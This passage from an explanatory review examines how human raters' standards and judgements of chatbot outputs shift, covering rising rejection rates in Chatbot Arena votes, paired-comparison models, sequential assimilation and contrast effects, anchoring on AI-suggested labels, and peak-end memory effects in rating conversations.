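| All votes on unchanged pairs | 17.1 | 1.71 |
| The same, adjusted for type of prompt and conversation | 17.1 | 1.57 |
| Easy English prompts, one exchange only | 14.7 | 1.30 |
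| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 13.0 | 1.41 |
| Open-weight models | 23.2 | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 11.9 | 1.16 |
| All votes, comparing only within periods between changes to the voting page | 17.1 | 1.03 |

The smaller rises mostly come from subsets with fewer rejections to begin with. In every row except the last, the monthly rise is roughly a tenth of the average.

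Harder prompts are the most serious rival explanation, since people who learn what AI can do may ask more of it. The log doesn't include the text of the prompts, but it records their language and length, and labels for features such as whether they need specialist knowledge. One language model assigned these labels for the whole period using the same criteria. The recorded features explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair, so others could matter. If the unrecorded features shifted as strongly as the recorded ones, they could account for the whole trend only if all the features together explained about 23% of the variation. That seems unlikely, but comparing votes on identical prompts would be the best test. The closest available subset is prompts that recur very often. The rise there is 1.61 points a month, but the votes are so few that the true figure could be zero.

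Companies can also change how they run a fixed model, for example by adding a hidden instruction or limiting the length of its answers. Many such changes would alter how much the model writes. Of the 40 models that Chen and colleagues checked, only eight had answers of stable length. The answers of gpt-4-0125-preview, for example, became about 4% shorter each month. But rejections also rose when both models in a pair were among the eight stable ones.

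The website's public code shows 56 changes to the voting page during the period, eleven of them large. Rejections jumped by an average of 1.6 points, up or down, both at the large changes and at other dates. Most of the periods between changes lasted a few days. Comparing votes only within these periods reduces the trend to 1.03 points a month. This is the least favourable result for the idea that standards rose, but it is still well over half of the original trend.

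A change in the voters is therefore the best explanation for most of the rise. It is harder to judge how far this applies to paid raters, because Arena's voters are volunteers who write their own prompts and follow no rubric. A written definition of "acceptable" might reduce a contractor's drift, but reading the newest models' answers all day might increase it. The study also cannot show what happens within a session, because voters cast only about three votes each on these pairs. Even the most active 1% averaged fewer than a hundred over the fifteen months, whereas WebGPT's busiest contractors each made roughly two thousand comparisons. Because the votes were blind, they also cannot show whether people come to trust a model they know by name.

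### Adaptation-level theory

Chen and colleagues explain the rise with adaptation-level theory, which the American psychologist Harry Helson developed in the mid-twentieth century. It holds that people judge a thing against a reference level that combines everything of its kind they have experienced. Lockhead, in *Context Defines Psychology*, gives the example of a weight that may seem light or heavy depending on the context. A voter's reference for a chatbot's answer would include answers from every other chatbot the voter has used. As those answers improve, the reference rises, and an answer that once seemed acceptable falls below it. This would explain why newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote, since many had probably used better models elsewhere.

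The theory also implies that a single impressive answer should have little effect. Suppose, for simplicity, that a voter's reference is the plain average of 50 past answers, all of quality 3. One answer of quality 5 would raise it only to 3.04, while fifty answers of quality 4 would raise it to 3.5.

Chen and colleagues could test this because the site, not the voter, chose which models appeared. They looked at the better model in each voter's previous recorded vote. If that model was rated 100 points higher, the chance of a rejection in the next vote was 0.11 percentage points lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero. When they compared each voter only with themselves, the chance was 0.25 percentage points lower, so voters were very slightly milder after seeing a strong model. However, the test used the model's overall rating rather than the quality of its answer, and the previous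 vote might have been weeks earlier. The test could therefore have missed a brief effect between answers seen seconds apart.

The evidence fits the theory but does not prove it. Nobody recorded which other AI systems the voters had used. The average rating of the models on the site also rose almost in a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily over the same months would fit the votes equally well. Rejections did not change consistently when individual top models arrived. They fell by 1.3 points when a new GPT-4 Turbo appeared in April 2024, then jumped by 5.0 points when a version of GPT-4o appeared in May. Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment in which people would use either stronger or weaker AI systems and then rate the same saved answers.

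Raters' standards do not always rise. Chen and colleagues cite a study of an online labour market by Filippas, Horton and Golden, in which average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching improvement in the work.

### Why comparisons resist drift

Exam researchers have a simple explanation for why choices between two answers can stay the same while standards change. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, sets out the derivation, which Andrich published in 1978. In the notation used earlier, and ignoring the pull of earlier items, the probability of preferring A is

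P(A preferred to B) = σ((q_A − s) − (q_B − s)) = σ(q_A − q_B)

The severity s appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. With qualities of 2 and 1, as in the earlier example, a rater chooses A about 73% of the time. If severity rises from 0 to 1.5, the impressions fall to 0.5 and −0.5, but their difference is still 1, so the probability stays at 73%. In an absolute rating, s appears only once, so it does not cancel. The chance that the rater would accept A on its own, σ(q_A − s), falls from 88% to 62%.

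Bramley and Oates (2010), in *Rank ordering and paired comparisons*, give an example from exam marking. A severe examiner may give two pieces of work a B and a lenient examiner may give both an A, yet the examiners can still agree on which piece is better. Asking examiners to compare the pieces requires no estimate of each examiner's severity, unlike the corrections that exam boards make with the Rasch model.

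### When severity does not cancel

Severity can return through the way analysts count votes. When Chen and colleagues calculated the models' overall ratings, they counted "both are bad" as half a win for each model, like a tie. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the votes that have a winner. If 64% of all votes have a winner, its score is about 61%, which corresponds to a lead of 75 rating points. If harsher voters reduce that 64% to 50%, its score drops to 58% and its lead to 58 rating points. Voters prefer it just as often as before, but the gap between the two models looks smaller. (Ratings that left out all ties and rejections gave the researchers almost the same order of models.)

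Nor does severity cancel between ratings given at different times, as with the morning and afternoon marks described earlier. If it is s₁ for A and s₂ for B, the formula becomes

P(A rated above B) = σ(q_A − q_B + s₂ − s₁)

If A and B are equally good but the rater has become 0.4 harsher by the time B appears, A will be rated higher 60% of the time. A developer who compares this year's approval rate with last year's takes the same risk. Long answers can cause a milder form of this problem within a single comparison. Bramley points out that an examiner has to remember the first script while reading the second, and may fall back on a private standard such as "this one is a good A".

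A change in attention has a different effect. A rater who reads carelessly is less sensitive to differences in quality, which a multiplier, a, can represent:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a × (q_A − q_B))

With a difference of 1, a rater whose a is 1 chooses A 73% of the time. If a falls to 0.5, this drops to 62%, and if a falls to 0, the rater is guessing. Severity still cancels out, but the better answer wins less often. Volunteers may be especially prone to such a decline. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) notes that open sites do not explicitly reward careful voting. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's equivalent of Chatbot Arena, says that some users may not read both answers carefully. If Arena's voters had become less attentive during 2024, the stronger model's share of wins should have moved towards 50%, but it did not.

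Raters can also change how much they value one quality, such as length or formatting. Bramley notes that the method lets judges differ in severity but requires them to share an idea of what makes work good. To see what happens if that idea changes, split the difference in quality into substance and style, where w is the weight that raters give to style:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((substance_A − substance_B) + w × (style_A − style_B))

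Suppose answer A is 0.5 better in substance and answer B is 1 better in style. If w, the weight raters give to style, is 0.3, they choose A 55% of the time. If w rises to 0.8, they choose A only 43% of the time, so the preference reverses although neither answer has changed.

Style affects these votes. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula in much this way. Length had the largest effect, and adjusting for style moved GPT-4o-mini below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet well up the ranking. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,113 votes from the French site. When users voted after one exchange, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 30.1% higher odds of winning. After longer conversations, its odds were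 only 7.4% higher. Users chose whether to continue, so the longer conversation may not have caused the difference. The study also compared two kinds of conversation here, rather than tracking a change over time.

Chen and colleagues' flat result for 2024 does not rule out a change in how much style influenced voters. If voters had come to care less about length, stronger models would have lost some votes where their answers were long and gained some where they were short. These changes could cancel out in an average over all pairs, even as individual models moved up or down the ranking.

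## Influence of earlier items: assimilation, contrast and anchoring

Severity usually drifts over hours or months, but the item a rater has just judged can affect the next judgement. Psychologists call any influence of earlier items or answers a sequential effect. In the formula for a rater's impression of an output, this effect is part of h, the influence of earlier items, and it can work in either direction.

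Suppose a rater has just given an excellent answer 5 out of 5, and the next answer deserves a 3. Assimilation would pull the second score toward the first, to 3.3 for example, whereas contrast might lower it to 2.7 because the answer seems weak beside the excellent one. Anchoring means starting from some value and adjusting too little, so a rater who would have given a 3 unaided might give a 4 because the screen shows a suggested score of 5. A rater's own previous score can also be an anchor, so anchoring is one possible cause of assimilation.

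### Separating the previous rating from the previous item

Assimilation and contrast can happen at the same time, because a rater may remember both the previous item and the number they gave it. An answer can look worse next to a good one while the high number that the rater has just used is still a convenient starting point. To separate the two, researchers use an equation that Jesteadt, Luce and Green put forward in 1977:

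R_t = b₀ + b₁ × S_t + b₂ × R_t−1 + b₃ × S_t−1 + error

R_t is the rating of the current item and S_t is its quality, which researchers measure separately, for instance by averaging other people's ratings. R_t−1 and S_t−1 are the rating and quality of the previous item. A positive b₂ means that ratings move towards the previous rating, and a negative b₃ means that they move away from the previous item's quality.

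Leaving the previous answer out of an analysis can reverse the apparent effect of the previous item. In *Serial dependence in estimates of the monetary value of coins*, Morimoto and Makioka (2022) showed people between 8 and 32 coins for half a second and asked how many there were. When the researchers left out the previous estimate, each extra coin in the previous display seemed to raise the next estimate by 0.053. When they included it, each extra coin in the previous display lowered the next estimate by 0.089, while each extra coin in the previous estimate raised it by 0.179. People give higher estimates when they see more coins, so in the simpler analysis the influence of their previous estimates had looked like an effect of the coins.

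Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, found the same pattern in ratings of facial attractiveness. They analysed ratings from 25 students, who each scored 80 faces twice on a scale from 1 to 8, and measured each face's attractiveness by a separate group's average rating. When the previous face was equally attractive, a student's rating rose by 0.21 points for each point by which their previous rating was higher (assimilation). When the previous rating was the same, it fell by 0.23 points for each point by which the previous face was more attractive (contrast). All 25 students showed some contrast, and 24 showed assimilation.

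These two pulls almost cancelled out when students rated the previous face as they usually would. A face one point more attractive typically received a rating about 1.09 points higher. That higher rating raised the next one by 0.23 points (0.21 × 1.09), and the more attractive face lowered it by about the same amount. The next rating was therefore influenced mainly by the student's error on the previous face, meaning how much too high or too low that rating was.

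Further experiments suggest that assimilation and contrast have different causes. In a study that Huang and colleagues describe, Pegors and colleagues (2015) had people alternate between rating the darkness of hair and the attractiveness of faces. A high number for hair darkness raised the next attractiveness rating, although the two questions were unrelated. Huang and colleagues alternated faces with ringtones and found that a pleasant ringtone did not make the next face look worse, but students' ratings of the face still shifted slightly towards the number they had given the ringtone. Contrast therefore seems to need items of the same kind, whereas assimilation comes partly from the number itself. If text works the same way, a rater who moves from a poem to code could show less contrast but still rate the code closer to the score they gave the poem.

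Assimilation may also arise partly because some people press the same key again out of habit. The influence of the previous rating was 0.21 when students pressed a key and 0.16 when they said their ratings aloud, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

### How far an error carries

If each rating directly affects only the next one, the effect fades quickly. Suppose a rater scores an output 2 points too high. At Huang and colleagues' rate of 0.21, the next score will be 0.21 × 2 = 0.42 points too high. That error raises the following score by 0.21 × 0.42, or about 0.09 points, and the one after that rises by about 0.02. The errors in all the later scores add up to about 0.53 points, including the 0.42 in the first.

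Feedback weakens the effect. In another experiment, after 32 other students rated each face, Huang and colleagues showed them its average rating for 0.8 seconds. The pull of the previous rating was 0.14, which would reduce the gain in the example from 0.42 to 0.28. Contrast shrank from −0.11 to −0.07 standard deviations. According to the paper's abstract, feedback eliminated the contrast, but −0.07 was still just significant. Developers could seldom give such feedback on creative writing or open-ended advice, because they collect preference labels partly to learn the average judgement.

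A positive b₂ can also result from slow drift in a rater's severity. If a student was generous for the first half of the experiment and strict for the second, neighbouring ratings would resemble each other even if none of them influenced the next. The equation has no term for the time of day or the stage of the session, so this drift can inflate the apparent carry-over. A pause between items might reduce the influence of the last score, but it would do little to correct a gradual shift in the rater's standard.

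### Assimilation among trained essay raters

The students rated faces seconds apart, with no rubric and nothing at stake. In *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017) studied 88 trained raters marking the English test of a Chinese college entrance exam in 2011. Over five days, the raters gave 146,727 scores to 67,500 short essays, or about 330 per rater per day. The marking system distributed the essays at random, so the quality of one essay was unrelated to the quality of the one before it.

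Zhao and colleagues counted how many of a rater's previous nine scores were in the top band, from 16 to 20 points out of 20. They adjusted for the student's results on other parts of the test. An essay that followed nine high scores received 1.79 points more than one that followed none. Runs of nine high scores were very rare, however. A more ordinary comparison is between four high scores and one:

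1.79 × (4/9 − 1/9) ≈ 0.6 points

That is about 13% of a standard deviation, which is small for most purposes. But Zhao and colleagues note that a difference of a point or two among the best essays could decide whether a student got into university.

Experienced raters were less affected by what they had recently marked, though they were neither harsher nor more lenient overall. For a rater with average experience, the difference between nine high scores and none was 1.69 points. It shrank by 0.12 points for each additional high-stakes exam the rater had marked, so five more exams would bring it down to about 1.1.

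Raters who often disagreed with their colleagues showed much stronger assimilation. An essay went to a third rater when the first two scores differed by at least four points, which happened to 11% to 26% of a rater's essays, depending on the rater. The predicted effect was 2.4 points larger for the rater with the highest percentage than for the rater with the lowest. Seven of the 88 raters showed no clear effect.

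The analysis accounts for differences in leniency between raters, but not for changes in one rater's leniency over time. A rater who was lenient on Tuesday and strict on Thursday would have more high scores among the previous nine on Tuesday and would also give the current essay a higher score. Some of the 1.79 points could therefore be slow drift. A finding by Attali (2011) suggests that drift does not explain all of it. Zhao and colleagues report that this study, of professional raters on another large test, found less assimilation when more time passed between ratings. Assimilation caused by a standard drifting over hours should not depend much on the gap between two essays.

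Earlier essay experiments had mostly found contrast. In one described by Zhao and colleagues, college students scored the same mediocre essays higher after reading poor essays than after reading good ones. Participants in these experiments were usually untrained and marked only a few essays. Zhao and colleagues suggest that raters assimilate when the essays are alike and the work is tiring and almost automatic. If they are right, preference labelling at ten seconds an item would encourage assimilation more than a careful ten-minute comparison. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and another study with a similar method found contrast in a medical licensing exam.

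Similarity between items may also affect whether a score moves toward the previous one or away from it. *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* (Kramer, 2017) reports that Damisch and colleagues found assimilation between consecutive gymnasts' scores at the 2004 Olympics. In follow-up experiments that varied the athletes' apparent nationality, judges' scores moved together when both gymnasts seemed to come from the same country and apart when they seemed to come from different ones. Raters of AI outputs might similarly give closer scores to two replies in the same recognisable style, though this is a guess.

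### When the order of items imitates a sequential effect

Kramer's own study shows how easily the order of items can mislead an analyst. It covers 3,872 scores from the synchronised diving finals of the 2012 and 2016 Olympics, where 11 judges scored eight pairs of divers over five or six rounds. Across each whole event, judges' scores correlated positively with their own previous scores (between 0.04 and 0.29, depending on the event), which looks like assimilation.

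But divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and make more mistakes, so high scores cluster in the early rounds and low scores in the late ones. When Kramer compared scores only within rounds, the correlation became negative in six of the eight events (−0.19 to −0.36) and was about zero in the other two. Kramer concludes that Olympic diving judges show contrast.

Even this result is less secure than it looks, because short sequences tend to produce negative correlations by chance. If a pair of divers is the best of the eight, the next pair is one of the other seven, who are worse on average. With eight dives in random order, this alone gives an expected correlation of about −1/7, or −0.14. A correlation of −0.19 is only slightly stronger than that, though −0.36 is much stronger. The organisers also draw the diving order once and keep it for every round. If a weak pair happens to follow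 a strong one, it does so five or six times, so the rounds are not independent evidence.

A similar problem can arise in AI rating when outputs of the same quality are grouped together. Suppose a rater with no sequential bias judges 50 outputs from a weak model, all worth 2, and then 50 from a strong model, all worth 4. The rater's random error has a standard deviation of 1. Neighbouring ratings will correlate at about 0.5, because almost every output sits next to another of the same quality. Anyone who looked only at that correlation would wrongly conclude that the rater showed strong assimilation.

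Adding the current output's quality to the equation removes the false effect if quality is measured accurately. Otherwise, some of the difference between the models will still show up as assimilation. A useful check is to test whether the next item appears to affect the current rating, since a rater cannot be influenced by something they have not seen. Morimoto and Makioka found that the number of coins in the next display had no significant effect on the current estimate. If the next output seemed to affect the current rating, the order of the items would be the likely explanation.

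### Order effects in data annotation

The closest evidence on how people rate AI outputs comes from people who label text to train and test language software. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, reanalysed several sets of labels from crowd workers. In one set, workers had scored machine translations on a 100-point slider, in batches of 100. These scores are absolute ratings of a model's output, though the models were older and simpler than today's chatbots.

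The translation scores showed far less assimilation than the face ratings. Each additional point in a worker's previous score was associated with an increase of 0.03 points in the next score among good workers, and 0.19 points among workers whom the quality checks had rejected. At the good workers' rate, a rater who scores one translation 20 points too high adds only 0.6 points to the next.

| Part of the batch | Good workers | Rejected workers |
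|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.044 | 0.179 |
| Middle third | 0.032 | 0.173 |
| Last third | 0.015 | 0.225 |

The effect faded as good workers went through the batch, but not in rejected workers. Good workers were perhaps still learning how to use the scale at the start. These figures may understate the influence of the previous score, because the equation Mathur and colleagues used includes the current translation's quality but not the previous one's. Any contrast with the previous translation would cancel some of the assimilation to its score. In the coin experiment, the influence of the previous estimate was 0.100 when Morimoto and Makioka tested it alone and 0.179 when they also included the previous number of coins.

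A small bias can still matter if all the workers share it. Everyone who judged a batch of translations saw it in the same order, so each translation followed the same one for every worker. Translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one, and the gap was still 0.12 when the scores of 15 workers were averaged. Some of this gap probably arose by chance from the ordering, since the comparison doesn't account for the translations' own quality and a carry-over of 0.03 would produce a gap of only about 0.07. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker the items in a different random order, so that the error varies between workers and averaging reduces it.

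Raters may agree with each other less if they see the items in different orders. When everyone sees the same order, they share some errors, which count as agreement. A developer who changes from one fixed order to many random ones could therefore see agreement fall while the average labels become more accurate.

Workers choosing between two answers tended instead to alternate, once Mathur and colleagues had excluded those who gave the same answer throughout. In one task, workers read two sentences and said which of the events described had happened first. In a second, they said whether one sentence followed from another. In the first task, the odds of an answer were 43% lower if a worker with at least 60% accuracy had just given it. A worker with no other reason to favour either answer would repeat the last one about 43% of the time instead of 50%. In the second task, they would repeat it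 about 48% of the time.

Contrast could explain this, but so could the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one answer makes the other answer more likely to come next. A worker who has chosen "true" four times in a row may doubt that the fifth item is also true, even though the items are in random order.

#### Hate speech and subjective language

Raters' judgements can depend on the order of the questions about an item as well as the order of the items. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 crowd workers label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each worker to one of five layouts.

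| Layout | Labelled as hate speech (%) | Labelled as offensive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8 | 51.6 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2 | 58.5 |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 33.5 | 54.4 |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 31.8 | 59.0 |

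When workers went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, they applied a label more often if it came in the first pass, by 4.6 percentage points for offensive language and 1.7 points for hate speech. By the second pass, they had already seen every tweet and answered a related question about it. They had also been working longer, so tiredness could have contributed. The layout also affected models trained on the labels. Those trained on labels from the single screen were the worst at recognising offensive language, with a balanced accuracy of 77%, compared with 79% to 80% for the other four layouts. In a follow-up, *Order effects in annotation tasks* (2024), Beck, Eckman and colleagues found that annotators' labels also depended on the order in which they saw the items.

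*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) includes an annotator's description of a contrast effect. Three people rated 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective), each in a different random order. Four months later, two of them rated 250 of the texts again. In an interview, one annotator said that after several subjective texts in a row they might have started to look for signs of objectivity, and so rated the next texts as more objective. This is one person's impression, and Gailit and colleagues did not test it against the scores. The two annotators' first and second scores correlated at only 0.58 and 0.42, but most of the 250 texts were ones on which the annotators had originally disagreed, so low consistency was likely anyway.

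#### Earlier items as useful context

An earlier item can influence a judgement without causing an error. Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019), in *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, had crowd workers rate the emotion in 2,574 short clips of people talking about their lives. Some workers heard the clips of each monologue in order, while others heard clips from all the speakers in random order. The speakers had rated their own emotions after each part of the recording, so the researchers could compare the workers' labels with the speakers' ratings.

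Workers who heard the clips in order came slightly closer to the speakers' own ratings but agreed with each other less. For recordings made outside the exam period, their ratings of how calm or excited the speaker felt differed from the speaker's own by an average of 1.67 points, compared with 1.82 for workers who heard the clips in random order. Shuffling the turns of a conversation to prevent sequential effects would similarly remove information that raters need, so it makes more sense to keep each conversation whole and shuffle the order of the conversations.

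### Anchoring on first examples and suggested labels

At the start of a job, a rater has no recent scores to compare with and must build a scale from the instructions and the first few items. A rater who gives an excellent first output a 4 has little room left to score better ones higher. Good workers relied most on their last score at the start of each batch of translations, and this assimilation faded as they saw more items, which fits this idea. The evidence is indirect, however, because nobody varied which translation came first. The slider's starting position at the midpoint may also have acted as an anchor.

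Suggested labels are a more obvious anchor. To save time, developers often have an AI system label the items first and ask people to correct the mistakes. A simple way to describe the danger is

final rating = own judgement + a × (suggestion − own judgement)

where a is 0 for a rater who ignores the suggestion and 1 for a rater who copies it. If a rater would have given an output 3 and the system suggests 5, an a of 0.3 produces a rating of 3.6. Everyone who sees the same suggestion moves in the same direction, so averaging more raters doesn't help. The raters also agree with each other more, which makes the labels look better than they are.

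*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. In the experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers in the United States looked at ten tables from company reports and judged whether the greenhouse gas emissions figure shown with each was correct. The screen attributed the figures to an AI, but the researchers had written them so that they could control which were wrong. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

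Beck and colleagues randomly varied three things. Half of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to reject it. Half were offered a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the others.

Only the requirement to type in a figure made a clear difference. Neither the quality of the first three suggestions nor the bonus had a meaningful effect. Workers who had to type in a figure rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. They were slightly more accurate in the raw data, at 68% against 66%, but this difference disappeared after adjustment for other factors. The safety report mentions the missed errors but not the reduction in false alarms.

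A week earlier, about 1,230 of the workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate. Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these workers might explain the difference.

The type of error mattered far more than any of this. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. A developer cannot expect people to correct an AI system's mistakes on a task they could not have done themselves. The amount of anchoring cannot be determined from this experiment, because workers who did not understand the rules might have made the same mistakes without a suggestion, and there was no comparison group that worked without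 suggestions.

Other research gives mixed results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks that suited their work, whereas five of the nine that did used crowd workers with no stake or expertise in the tasks. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases and cadets at the United States Military Academy in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. Participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice, which may have protected them because they already had a judgement to defend, whereas the workers who checked emissions figures saw the suggestion from the start.

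### Side-by-side comparisons

Direct evidence on preference labels is scarce, so most of what follows is inferred from other tasks. If a very good pair makes both outputs in the next pair look worse by the same amount, the effect cancels out when the rater compares them, just as severity does. The rater might still reject both, but in the Chatbot Arena votes described earlier, people were no more likely to vote "both are bad" when their previous vote had included a higher-rated model.

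The output that the rater reads first may matter more than the previous pair, because it sets the standard for judging the second. If the rater reads A first, contrast makes B seem further from A than it is. If contrast stretches the difference by a fifth, a lead of 1 in log-odds becomes 1.2, and the rater prefers the better output 77% of the time instead of 73%. If assimilation shrinks the difference by a fifth, the figure falls to 69%. The better output is still more likely to win in both cases, but a reward model would learn too large a gap from contrast and too small a gap from assimilation.

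A preference for whichever output came first does more harm, because it adds a constant, b:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(q_A − q_B + b)

If the first output's advantage, b, is 0.3, the rater picks the first of two equally good outputs 57% of the time. If A is shown first and B is better by 0.2, the rater still picks A 52% of the time. When a developer shows each model's outputs first equally often, the advantage favours neither model overall, but it can still make individual labels wrong.

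Raters may also be influenced by which side they chose last time. The closest parallel is the task about the order of events, where workers choosing between two sentences tended to alternate sides. If raters of AI outputs alternated as strongly, an output on the left with a lead of 1 would win 78% of the time after a right-hand choice, but only 67% of the time after a left-hand one. The size of the effect could be quite different for AI outputs, because those workers were answering a factual question about short sentences. A rater who has spent ten minutes checking the sources behind two long answers has much more to base a choice on than which side they chose last.

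## Memory of impressive and recent outputs

A rater who compares two short answers on one screen needs little memory, because both texts stay in view. A rater who has to score a forty-turn conversation, or say at the end of a day which of two models was better, is unlikely to reread everything first, so the rating depends partly on what they remember.

### Judging as one goes and judging from memory

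Psychologists distinguish two ways of reaching an overall opinion, on-line and memory-based judgement (Hastie and Park, 1986, *The Relationship Between Memory and Judgment*). In on-line judgement, people form an impression as information arrives and adjust it with each new piece. They can then report the impression even if they have forgotten most of what produced it. In memory-based judgement, people have no opinion until someone asks for one, so they judge from whatever they recall.

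A rater who knows from the start that they will have to score a chatbot's politeness can keep a running impression as they read. If they learn this only at the end, the first thing they recall may be a single rude reply.

Hastie and Park noted that researchers had rarely found strong links between what people remembered and how they judged, and that the results often contradicted each other. On-line judgement would explain this, because people may keep an opinion after forgetting the reasons for it. Moser's *Does Memory Affect Judgment?* (1992) argued that these results were partly due to how researchers measured memory. Most had asked people to recall the original information. In a direct comparison, people's judgements were linked to a measure that the participants generated themselves, but not to their recall of the original information. A developer who asks raters which outputs they remember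 may therefore learn little about what determined their ratings.

Memory matters most when raters score long conversations, give a model one overall rating after seeing many of its outputs, or answer a survey at the end of a session. Researchers sometimes shorten the material to reduce the load. For *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), people compared pairs of tutoring conversations, some originally 60 turns long. In internal tests, raters had gone back and forth in the longer conversations and taken much more time to choose, so the researchers cut every conversation to five turns, reasoning that the first few turns usually set the tone. This also removed any evidence of how well the tutor finished.

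In *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), the conversations were too long for annotators to read in full. They read the first 25 turns, 25 from the middle, 25 near the end and a few random turns in between, then scored the whole conversation from 1 to 5. A serious mistake in an unread stretch could not affect the score.

### Early, late and striking moments

In psychology, a primacy effect is extra weight given to what came first, and a recency effect is extra weight given to what came last. Both can occur at once, in which case the middle counts least. According to psychological research reviewed in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), the recency effect is stronger when people judge without delay.

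In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a model of how people update an opinion as evidence arrives. For a rater who is estimating quality, a simple version is

S_k = S_(k−1) + w(x_k − S_(k−1))

S_k is the rater's impression after turn k, x_k is the quality of that turn, and w is how far the impression moves from its previous value towards x_k, as a share of the gap. Suppose w is 0.4 and the impression starts at the quality of the first turn. If a chatbot's five turns have qualities of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 2, the impression stays at 4 until the last turn, then falls by 0.4 × 2 to 3.2. If the bad turn comes first, the impression starts at 2 and climbs through 2.8, 3.28 and 3.57 to 3.74. The rater therefore prefers the conversation that started badly, although both have an average quality of 3.6.

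With these settings, the five turns have the following weights in the final impression:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (%) | 13 | 9 | 14 | 24 | 40 |

The first turn counts for more than the second because it sets the starting value, so the rule produces a little primacy as well as strong recency. A rater would reach the plain average only by letting w shrink, from 1/2 at the second turn to 1/3 at the third and so on. The rule also describes on-line judgement, since the rater only has to keep one running score. Recency can therefore appear in ratings even if the rater has forgotten nothing.

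According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last moment. The length of the experience hardly matters, which psychologists call duration neglect. Suppose a rater scores a conversation by averaging its best turn and its last turn. A conversation whose turns are worth 3, 3, 5, 3 and 3 gets a 4, although its average is 3.4. One whose turns are worth 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3 gets only 3.5, although its average is 3.8. The conversation with the lower average gets the higher score because of one excellent reply.

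Selective recall means that some kinds of cases come to mind more easily than others, so the cases a rater remembers are a biased sample of those they saw.

### Tests of the peak-end rule

The first explicit test dates from 1993. *From Experience to Memory* describes how Fredrickson and Kahneman had people watch short, plotless film clips, some pleasant and some unpleasant, and continuously move a slider to show how they felt. Afterwards the viewers rated each clip as a whole. Their most extreme and final slider readings predicted these ratings best.

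*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* recounts a better-known experiment in which people held a hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, most chose the longer one, which involved more pain but ended less painfully.

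Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined the results of many such studies and found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effects of an experience's beginning or its duration. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, report that the correlation across these studies' 174 effect sizes was 0.58 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.66), while the effect of duration was close to zero.

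In the same meta-analysis, the plain average predicted people's later ratings about as well as the peak and end did. An experience with a good peak and a good end usually has a good average too, so the correlation does not show that people ignore everything in between. The studies that Li, Yi and colleagues review suggest that the peak-end rule works best for intense and unpleasant experiences with a clear ending, such as a painful medical procedure. The average predicted later ratings better for holidays, whole days and complex, mixed experiences. In the study of whole days, people largely ignored the ending, and peaks mattered mainly when people compared one day with another.

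Reading a chatbot's replies is a mild and mixed experience, so there is no strong reason to expect the peak-end rule to predict overall judgements better than a plain average. But the finding about comparisons leaves open the possibility that peaks matter more when someone has to say which of two models was better overall. Most raters answer within minutes, whereas in a study cited by Li, Yi and colleagues, the influence of peaks and ends faded somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event. By then, people relied more on general knowledge.

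The wording of the question may also matter. In a study of well-being, Back (2025) found that peak and end effects depended on whether people answered a global or a more specific question. Asking a rater how many of a model's answers contained an error might therefore distort their judgement less than asking how good the model was.

### Ratings of whole conversations

Smith and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI Research, looked for recency effects in chatbot ratings. Crowd workers talked to one of four bots for six turns each. After every reply, they marked whether it was engaging, human-like or interesting, and at the end they rated the bot from 1 to 5. The researchers used the marks from the six turns to predict the final rating. Marks from later turns generally predicted it better, which Smith and colleagues call a possible recency bias.

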